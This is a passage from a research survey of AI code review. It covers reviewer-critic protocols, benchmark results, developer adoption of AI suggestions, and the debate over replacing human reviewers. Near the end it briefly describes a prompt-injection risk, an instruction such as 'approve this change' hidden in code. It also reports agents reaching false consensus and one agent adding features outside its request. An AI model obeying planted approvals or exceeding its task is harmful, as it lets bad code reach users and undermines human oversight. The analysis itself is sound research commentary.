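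The skeptical reviewer caught all 48 flawed pieces, but so did every other role except the risk manager, so skepticism did not improve detection here. The skeptical reviewer also flagged 5 of the 48 clean pieces, or 10.4% (95% interval 4.5% to 22.2%), and the two adversarial roles together produced 11 of the 12 false alarms. Every role saw the same clean pieces, so a few awkward ones may account for several of these alarms.

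The sceptical role had almost no room to improve on the other two, which already caught every flaw. The test shows the possible downside of a sceptical role when errors are easy to catch, but not whether it would help with hard ones.

The choice of prompt and model mattered more than the reviewer's role. On paired code samples, switching from a "closed" prompt to a "clean-aware" one cut a DeepSeek model's false alarm rate from 20.8% to zero and kept recall at 100%. In a comparison of four models, DeepSeek and Gemini raised no false alarms on 48 clean code samples, while the older GPT-4o mini raised 38.

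None of these experiments isolates the effect of telling a reviewer to attack the code in an ordinary software review. Shahriar and colleagues tested security verdicts, and the backtest study tested a specialised kind of error. Song compared ten ways of reviewing planted errors, none with an adversarial instruction. Jin and Chen found that asking for explanations and fixes can increase false rejections, but those requests aren't adversarial either. The best available estimate is that a reviewer told to find fault will report more real problems and more false alarms, in proportions that depend on how well the reviewer can tell them apart.

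### A critic for the reviewer

If the reviewer raises too many false alarms, a second agent could check its findings before anyone acts on them. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) tried something similar, using a "validator" to check the reviewers' comments. The validator reduced false alarms but sometimes removed comments about real bugs.

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, gave this second agent a larger role. Their critic looks for mistakes in the review and also for bugs that the reviewer missed. The protocol works like this:

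1. The main agent writes the code, which then stays frozen while the other agents discuss it.
2. A separate reviewer receives the original request and the code. It looks for bugs, mistakes in logic and neglected edge cases, then either approves the code or asks for changes.
3. A fresh critic gets the same material plus the review. It checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer overlooked any, then agrees or disagrees.
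4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer writes a new review in response. They continue until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds.
5. The main agent edits the code only after the review has settled. The new version then goes through the same process.

The work ends when the reviewer immediately approves a version and the critic agrees without arguing. If they argue first, the main agent has to edit the code again, even if they eventually decide it was fine. This is thorough, but it gives the agent another chance to break a working program.

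The prompt is neutral. It describes the reviewer as a senior software engineer and asks for specific bugs. The protocol is therefore adversarial only in the second sense, and its results can't show whether an aggressive reviewer would do better.

### Gains on contest problems

Qiu and Gill first tested the protocol on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them rated hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role. The strongest competing method was MARS, in which three reviewers work without seeing one another's comments and a fourth agent combines their reviews into a decision.

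| Method | Agents | All 105 problems | 57 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 solved |
| Self-critique | 1 | 77% | 35 solved |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 solved |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 solved |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 solved |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 solved |

The text gives higher figures for MARS, 85% overall and 43 hard problems. The table is probably right, because the text also gives MARS a lead of 5 points and three hard problems over the simpler methods, which matches only the table's figures. If the text's figures were correct, the critic's lead would shrink to about 2 points overall and disappear on the hard problems.

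Even the lead in the table is only five problems. If the reviewer and critic had solved everything that MARS solved plus five more, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Any problem that only MARS solved would weaken the evidence further.

The protocol's lead over the unreviewed code is ten problems, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many problems it gained and lost. Gaining ten and losing none would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.002), while gaining 20 and losing 10 would be much weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.10). Qiu and Gill report neither these counts nor any repeat runs.

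With the critic, the main agent could also go through several rounds of review and editing, whereas with one or two reviewers it could edit its code only once. The extra rounds might explain some of the gain. Giving the single reviewer the same number of rounds would test this.

### When the agents agree too easily

The advantage disappeared when Qiu and Gill scored the reviews directly, using SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real pull requests. A model compares each review with the comments that human reviewers left. The reviewer and critic had an F1 of 0.457, the lowest of the four methods. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two separate reviewers 0.503.

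In one pull request, the reviewer found a real bug and tentatively raised two or three other concerns. The critic accepted them all and added another speculative bug. A formatting step turned each into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated.

On another pull request, the reviewer approved the code and the critic raised a concern, which Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. MARS found the same bug and scored 0.667 on that pull request, while the reviewer and critic scored 0.286.

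Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning the agents agree without enough evidence in the code. The process rewarded agreement because the discussion couldn't settle without it. But someone who saw only the final review would have reason to trust it more, since two agents had apparently checked it.

More agents don't necessarily solve the problem. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a padding oracle. This is a flaw in which a program's responses help an attacker decrypt messages without the key. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

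To fix this, Qiu and Gill changed how the agents could disagree. The critic could now agree with a finding, cite code that contradicted it, or say that it seemed doubtful without being able to refute it. If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise or drop the finding. If the critic only had doubts, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the finding. The F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested.

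However, they wrote these rules after inspecting failures on the same benchmark and then measured the improvement on the same 100 pull requests. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting the prompt to those examples. A fairer test would use pull requests that nobody had looked at while revising the prompt.

The difference could also be partly chance. If F1 on individual pull requests has a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the methods' scores are uncorrelated, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.035. The lead of 0.030 over two separate reviewers would then be less than one standard error, and the rise of 0.076 from the original protocol would be about two. The methods' scores on the same pull requests are probably correlated, which would make the standard error smaller, but Qiu and Gill give no confidence intervals.

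The revised prompts also tell the reviewer to include any missed bug that the critic adds, whichever verdict the critic gives. This would prevent the failure in the second example even without the rule about citing code. The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show which of them helped.

The rules still let the critic agree without citing anything, and the reviewer then has to keep every finding unchanged. The agents could therefore repeat the first failure, in which the critic endorsed a list of weak concerns. Requiring a line of code or a failing input for each finding, including the undisputed ones, would fix this.

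### Repairing real projects

For the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, Qiu and Gill wrote the protocol as instructions that Claude Code could follow on its own. The agent resolved 75.2% of the issues with the reviewer and critic, 72.6% with MARS and 71.6% with no review. The protocol used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the unreviewed agent. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.)

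The protocol's net gain over no review is 18 issues. Both methods attempted the same 500 issues, so McNemar's test suits the comparison better than a test for separate samples. With separate samples, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the methods were equally good. Under McNemar's test, p would be about 0.03 if the protocol gained 39 issues and lost 21, and about 0.09 if it gained 59 and lost 41. Both cases give the same net gain, and Qiu and Gill don't report which is closer to the truth.

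The critic may not have caused the gain, whatever its size. Under the full protocol, the agent also had to submit a plan to the reviewer and critic before editing any code. The plan had to identify the root cause, alternative solutions and edge cases. Neither MARS nor the unreviewed agent had this stage. An agent that wrote such a plan and reviewed it once might have done as well with fewer tokens. The unreviewed agent also wasn't given 4.5 times as many tokens to use in some other way, for example to make several attempts and choose the best.

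This run used the original critic, too. The revised rules that did better on SWE-PRBench have no result on SWE-bench Verified.

The benchmark itself has faults. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that stronger tests reject 19.78% of the passing patches from the benchmark's top 30 agents. It puts the figure for all 39 agents at 18.6%. At the 18.6% rate, about 70 of the 376 patches that passed with the reviewer and critic would fail the stronger tests, nearly four times the 18-issue gain. Some of those failures would be unfair, because the stronger tests come from the official fix and can require behaviour not described in the issue.

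Models may also have seen the benchmark's solutions in training. Shen and colleagues cite evidence that models given an issue's text can name the files to change far more often for SWE-bench issues than for issues from other repositories. As with the contest problems that Xiang and colleagues used, remembered solutions could have raised scores both with and without review.

### A root cause and a speculative worry

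Qiu and Gill describe one issue where the critic helped and another where it failed to stop a harmful edit. The first comes from matplotlib, a charting library. When several charts share an axis, a program can hide the labels on the inner ones. Clearing a chart brought its hidden labels back, because the clearing method also reset the axis's stored settings for tick marks, the small lines along the axis. The lost settings were hidden state, since they belonged to the axis and didn't appear in the call that cleared the chart.

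Without review, the agent wrote 45 lines to restore the labels after the reset had wiped the settings. MARS produced a 50-line version of the same idea, and both patches failed the hidden tests. With the new protocol, the reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic caught it and the two agreed on a different repair. The main agent removed the overly broad reset and changed only the setting for grid lines, and this patch of about 20 lines passed.

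The critic seems to have caused the change of direction, because the reviewer alone had accepted the wrong approach. But the agent also had an instruction to identify the root cause in its plan, and the other two methods didn't have that instruction. With the same instruction, they might have looked beyond the visible symptom.

The second issue concerned astropy, a library for astronomers. A user wanted to specify header rows when writing a table in a particular text format. Without review, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that routed the option through the existing code and passed the tests. With the reviewer and critic, the patch grew to 32 lines and failed them.

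The trouble began during the planning discussion, when the reviewer asked, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The main agent added a new method for reading tables and removed an existing setting for where the data begins, although its prompt instructions were to fix exactly the issue described and not to add features.

Qiu and Gill blame the failure on a speculative concern that the critic should have rejected. But they don't show which edit failed the tests. The concern may have been reasonable, since people often want to read back a table they have written, and the implementation may have been faulty. The revised rules might not have helped, because they require evidence only when the critic disagrees with the reviewer, and here it agreed.

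Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks whether a proposed change is within the scope of the request. The agents could also have tested this concern simply by writing a table with the new header rows and trying to read it back. If that failed, they could have asked whether the user wanted reading to work too, and used the same test to check the fix.

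## How do AI reviewers do on real pull requests, and can they replace people?

Real pull requests don't come with a list of the problems a reviewer should find, so researchers usually measure whether an AI reviewer raises the same points as a person did, or whether developers act on its suggestions.

### How often one AI reviews another

AI tools now review many pull requests by coding agents, but these are still a small share of the total. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and identified 2,830,284 pull requests by agents. They detected an AI review on 248,641 of these, or 8.8%. The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, or 1.6% of all the agents' pull requests. Some pull requests got both kinds of review.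 The number of AI-reviewed pull requests grew from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted a pull request only if its text contained an agent's signature, such as the co-author line that Claude Code adds, or if it came from an account that the agent's vendor controls. They excluded 38% of the candidates, nearly always because the branch name was the only sign of an agent. The counts are therefore minimums, but the percentages could be off in either direction, because both agent authors and AI reviewers can go undetected without a signature. AI review can also be much more common inside a company, as it was at the firm He and colleagues studied.

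The 1.6% is based on products, so it doesn't show how many pull requests a different model reviewed. A product such as Copilot can run models from several developers, so when Copilot reviews its own work, a GPT model may be checking code from a Claude model. When Copilot reviews a change by Claude Code, the same Claude model could have written and reviewed it. Public records rarely name the model, so nobody can calculate the share for models from the share for products. The split between products mostly reflects how vendors package their tools. Copilot wrote and reviewed 80% of the same-product pull requests. Claude Code reviewed only 10 of its own pull requests, while other products reviewed 2,042 of them.

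The census also can't show whether the reviews caught any defects. Nobody knows how many defects these pull requests contained, and the number of comments is a poor substitute. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other products. A minority of pull requests with many comments produced most of that gap, and the changes may have differed in size, so the averages don't establish that Copilot reviews its own code more strictly. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also couldn't tell whether a person had reviewed the same pull requests.

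### Turning human comments into tests

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns human review comments into tests to score reviewers on real changes. In one example, a change to python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots, added a check on the layout of on-screen keyboards. The human reviewer noticed that the check looked inside the first row before confirming that it was a row. Given the faulty layout `[1]`, the check would crash instead of returning `False`. The test made from this comment supplies `[1]` and expects `False`.

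In this benchmark, called c-CRAB, a review tool comments on the original pull request. A coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, then revises the code using those comments. If the revised code passes the test, the tool gets credit for the issue. Codex described the keyboard problem in quite different words from the human reviewer, but its comment led to a revision that passed the test.

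Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 human comments and kept 234, from 184 pull requests. They dropped questions, praise and matters of taste. They also dropped comments that GPT-5.2 couldn't turn into a test that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and issues that the coding agent couldn't fix even with the human comment.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests that run the code (42) | Tests that inspect the source text (192) | All tests (234) |
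|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

With all four tools combined, the revised code passed 97 of the tests, or 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100% only because Zhang and colleagues kept just the issues the agent could fix from the human comment. A second person reviewing the same pull requests would almost certainly not have raised all 234 issues, but nobody tested how many they would raise.

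Claude Code's lead over Codex and PR-Agent comes entirely from the tests that inspect the source text, and those tests can be too narrow. In one change to PostHog, an analytics product, the author limited the names of certain columns to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type without a fixed limit. Claude Code also warned that 200 characters might be too few, but it suggested a weaker fix, raising the limit to 400. The test checked for the name of the unlimited type, so Claude Code got no credit for finding the problem.

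A tool can also score higher by commenting more, because a wrong comment doesn't lower its score unless it spoils the revision. Claude Code made 1,336 comments and got credit for 75 tests, while Codex made 324 and got credit for 47. A person who has to read every comment might prefer Codex. Claude Code may also have benefited because the same product revised the code in response to its comments. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tests the coding agent would have passed with no review, so it might have passed some of the credited tests anyway.

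Despite these problems, c-CRAB is a useful outside check on Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers, because its researchers come from two universities and SonarSource, the company that makes SonarQube.

Despite the low scores, two annotators judged 77 (84%) of 92 of the tools' comments, from six pull requests, useful, meaning that they pointed out a valid issue or an improvement. The sample is small, but it supports Zhang and colleagues' view that the tools and people mostly notice different things. The tools commented more than people on robustness and testing, and less on design, documentation and maintainability. In one project, a human reviewer asked the author to match the existing code by reading an environment variable directly instead of using a constant called `IS_COLAB`. A reviewer who saw only the change would have had no reason to suggest this.

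### Comparing comments with comments

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared AI comments directly with human ones. Eight models each reviewed 100 pull requests from the benchmark, which Qiu and Gill also used. GPT-5.2 then classified each AI comment as confirmed if a human reviewer had raised the same issue, plausible if it could be valid but wasn't in the human review, or fabricated if it was factually wrong or referred to code the reviewing model hadn't seen.

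Kumar also varied how much context the models were given. The smallest version had the diff, a short summary of the changes and some basic information. A larger one added surrounding code and notes on how it behaves, and the largest also had outlines of the tests. The last three columns of the table show the overall score for each version.

| Model | Human-raised issues found, smallest version | Comments judged fabricated, all versions | Score with diff | Score with surrounding code | Score with tests too |
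|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 31.5% | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 34.6% | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30.5% | 35.3% | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 22.7% | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| Mistral Small | 25.7% | 25.1% | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 41.7% | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 19.3% | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
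| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 35.3% | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |

The models found 21% to 31% of the issues that people had raised, although the paper's abstract gives the lower end as 15%. Several of these models are old, and even the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has since been replaced.

More surprisingly, every model scored lower with the most context than with the least. Kumar writes that scores fell at each step, but both Mistral models' scores rose slightly when the test outlines were added. He attributes the overall drop to models attending poorly to the changed lines when other code surrounds them, and he advises teams to give AI reviewers only the diff.

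The experiment doesn't fully support that advice. The overall score rewards recall and precision and subtracts points for fabricated and repetitive comments, so a model can score lower without finding fewer issues. The extra context may also have pushed out part of the diff. Kumar's target for the mix was 40% diff, 30% surrounding code, 20% test outlines and 10% other information. In the largest version, which had about 2,500 tokens, surrounding code and tests would take up 1,250 tokens, but that version was only about 500 tokens longer than the smallest. Even the smallest version had little room to spare, since the average pull request in the benchmark added 218 lines and removed 63.

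The models also couldn't choose what to read. Someone checking the NodeBB change needed to search the repository for one Redis key, and a fixed selection of nearby code might not have included it. Luo and colleagues' reviewer always had access to the repository, and the record of the agent's work helped it slightly. So extra material chosen in advance may distract a reviewer even if being able to look things up helps. Neither Kumar nor Zhang and colleagues compared a reviewer that could run the code with one that couldn't, although running the code confirmed the bypassed hook in cattrs.

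Kumar concludes that AI review is far below the level of human experts, but he had no human reviewers to compare with. He instead estimates from earlier literature that a second person would find 50% to 70% of the issues, and his conclusion depends on this estimate. If two people reviewing the same change agreed on only a third of their comments, the best models would already match a second human on this measure.

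The judge is another source of error. Kumar checked 30 of its decisions against the written criteria, and 83% matched. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 127 comments that GPT-5.2 had already judged, the two agreed on 79%.

### What developers do with the suggestions

Whether developers adopt a suggestion is a more practical measure than whether it overlaps with a human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations about particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. On GitHub, a reviewer can attach replacement code that the author can apply directly. Developers adopted 16.6% of the replacements from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

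AI agents, however, made 88,011 suggestions, compared with 25,673 from people. That works out to about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from people, so AI reviewers needed 3.4 times as many suggestions to contribute about the same number of accepted changes.

An AI suggestion can identify a real problem even if the developer doesn't adopt it. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if a later commit moved the line closer to the suggested code and the project merged the result. They then read 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received replies. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of them. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the issue differently, and in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it, but the researchers found no matching commit. In the last two groups, about a third of the suggestions they read, the AI reviewer had probably found something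 worth changing.

That sample can't explain the suggestions that nobody answered, and more than 85% of the conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. Authors may also find it easier to ignore a bot than a colleague whose approval they need, which would lower the AI's adoption rate even if its suggestions were equally good.

The adoption rate is very weak evidence about AI review of agent-written code, because only 928 of the 155,397 conversations that AI reviewers started were about such code. In 872 of those 928, the same agent wrote and reviewed the code.

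There is more data on people reviewing agents' code, with 6,519 conversations. These had 11.8% more rounds than conversations about human-written code, averaging about 1.97 comments instead of 1.76. Some of the extra comments came from the agents themselves. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked for part of a change to go in a separate pull request, and the agent agreed to create one but later said it couldn't. Conversations like that take up a reviewer's time without improving the code. He and colleagues found a similar overall difference, with 9% more human comments on AI-authored pull requests.

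### Separate reviewers in the Bun port

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works at Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

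The port used separate sessions for review, at least at the start. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner first had Claude translate three of the 1,448 files as a trial, then ran two adversarial reviews with Claude in sessions separate from the one that had made the changes. He divided the work among 64 agents only after this trial. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, also lists adversarial review among the techniques in Sumner's account.

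Sumner's instructions to the coding agents also made the reviewers' work easier. Rust's compiler has a borrow checker, which rejects code that might use memory unsafely, so an agent sometimes has to restructure the original code to satisfy it. Sumner told the agents to leave a note wherever they did this, so that people or agents who later compared the two versions wouldn't be confused. He also told them not to use raw pointers to get around the checker.

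Reviewing three files before translating the rest is a sensible way to catch a bad pattern before 64 agents repeat it. But one port can't show how much the separate sessions contributed, because nobody knows how the same code would have turned out without them. Sumner also had an advantage that most projects lack. The old program showed what the new one was supposed to do, so a reviewer could compare the two instead of working out what the user had wanted.

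### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace people as the default reviewers. The paper has no new data and makes three claims based on earlier research.

The first argument is that agents can meet every goal of code review more cheaply than people can. Agents can check every commit for defects without getting tired, enforce naming and style, and write explanations that spread knowledge through the team. They can also read the full files, the tests and the project's history, while a person often reads only the diff.

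Monperrus also argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. A reviewer faced with hundreds of plausible lines and passing tests will tend to approve the code, because proper scrutiny would take too long. Agents also write code faster than people can review it, so either the queue grows or the reviews get more superficial.

Finally, he claims that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for feedback. As agents get better at finding defects, people should have fewer left to catch, but a human review will take as long as before.

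Monperrus proposes ending compulsory human review only for routine changes, such as small features and bug fixes. People would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. Agents would also call in a person when they were uncertain.

The argument about volume has the best support. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review didn't keep pace as output tripled. But Monperrus goes too far when he says that human review of agents' code provides no genuine assurance. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the agent patches that had passed the tests, so careful reviewers catch problems that tests miss. The problem at a busy company may be that people don't have time to review carefully.

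There is less evidence for the claim that agents can do everything a human reviewer does. Monperrus relies heavily on agents' success at fixing issues in SWE-bench, but writing a fix is a different task from judging someone else's. On c-CRAB, four review tools together missed 58.5% of the issues that people had raised. Many of those concerned style or project conventions, but enforcing conventions is one of the goals Monperrus lists.

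Agent reviews are also less consistent than he suggests. He calls them "deterministic", but Song's scores varied widely between runs of the same set-up.

### Shared blind spots

The first serious objection is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistake as the AI author. A shared mistake is worse than an ordinary missed bug because the reviewer's approval gives people a reason to stop looking.

Monperrus mainly proposes running several independent agents, perhaps with different models, and merging a change only if they all agree. The extra reviewers add more if they miss different faults. In an experiment by Monperrus, Ron and Baudry, programs written by different models shared more failures than chance would predict, but voting still helped.

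Requiring agreement also creates more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of good changes, independently of one another, about 27% of good changes (1 − 0.9³) won't get all three approvals. Someone has to deal with those, so the number of human reviews may fall less than Monperrus hopes.

People also share blind spots with one another, as Knight and Leveson's students showed. The best argument for including a person is that people seem to notice different things from the models. In the c-CRAB results, no tool found most of the issues that people had raised, but the tools made many useful comments that weren't in the human reviews. A study cited by Kamalı and colleagues is less encouraging about combining the two, since reviewers with AI assistance found more minor issues but no more of the serious ones.

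Current practice is also far from using a panel of different models. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the product that wrote the code was the only AI reviewer on about 82% of the agent pull requests that had an AI review.

An attacker could exploit an AI reviewer more directly by hiding an instruction, such as "approve this change", in a comment or other text in the code. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem and that human reviewers don't have it. Even a claim that looks honest can affect a model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment when the prompt called vulnerable code safe. That claim was in the prompt, so a similar comment in the code might have a smaller effect. Still, these risks are a strong reason for a project that accepts changes from strangers to keep a person in charge of merging.

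### Accountability

If an approved change leaks customers' data, someone, possibly the person who approved it, has to explain the decision, repair the damage and perhaps face legal consequences. An AI reviewer can't do that, and it has nothing to lose by approving a bad change.

Many developers seem to want a responsible person behind a change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Respondents didn't automatically reject AI-written pull requests. Their willingness to put effort into reviewing one depended on it having a clear purpose, evidence beyond the automated checks, a contributor who answered questions, and someone to maintain the code after merging. These are stated preferences, which may differ from what busy people do.

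Some projects require human involvement. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, 118 of which had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

Monperrus replies that projects can govern AI review the way they govern their other automated checks, and that questions about privacy or fairness belong in product planning and in monitoring after release. He has a point that accountability doesn't require someone to read every line, since a manager can be responsible for work that other people checked. An approval without comments also records who made the decision without showing that they understood it.

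Making someone responsible for a change is only useful if they can influence the outcome. They need to know roughly what the change does and be able to stop it and get it fixed. A team could arrange this without line-by-line review, for instance by having the person who requested the change approve a description of its behaviour and the evidence that it works. No experiment has tested whether this catches as many serious problems as human code review.

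### Knowing what the software is for

The hardest objection for Monperrus to answer is that some mistakes can be caught only with knowledge that isn't written down. In the example of the inactive accounts, the code passed its tests, and only someone who knew that some customers rarely log in could see the mistake.

Zhong and colleagues' data show how often people bring in this kind of knowledge. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their conversations began with a question about its purpose or design, such as why the author had removed something. The figure was 17% for agents' code. AI reviewers seldom asked such questions, since more than 95% of their comments were about defects or improvements. People also made about 2,000 suggestions that passed on knowledge of the project, such as a renamed class or a local convention, and developers adopted 75.8% of them, the highest rate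 for any type of suggestion.

Monperrus replies that most pull-request reviews don't deliver much of this. Reviewers tend to discuss surface problems, and he thinks design documents and separate architecture reviews are a better place for larger questions. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest writing down a project's conventions where agents can read them. Both ideas should help with knowledge that people remember to record, but they won't help if nobody realised that an agent might interpret "inactive" differently.

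Monperrus makes an exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen, but those changes are hard to recognise. His system relies on agents to report when they are uncertain, and an agent that has misunderstood a request may not be uncertain. In HiL-Bench, the models resolved only a minority of the gaps in the software tasks by asking questions. If the authoring agent and the reviewing agent both think the request is clear, neither will call in a person.

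Keeping a human reviewer doesn't fully solve this either. A colleague who gets a diff with an empty description may know no more about the request than the agent did. The person who asked for the change is usually a better source, and asking them before the agent starts takes less work than finding out afterwards what they meant. Asking first also greatly improved the results in SWE-Clar.

Monperrus's view of the developer's role is closer to his critics' than his title suggests. He expects developers to spend more of their time specifying what they want and judging the results. Kamalı and colleagues also expect developers to stop inspecting every line and supervise agents instead. In their design, agents help to prepare the pull request, choose a reviewer and examine the code, but a person still makes the key decisions. They disagree with Monperrus mainly about routine changes that no agent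 has flagged. Monperrus would let agents merge them, while Kamalı and colleagues want people to keep enough contact with the code to understand it as a team.
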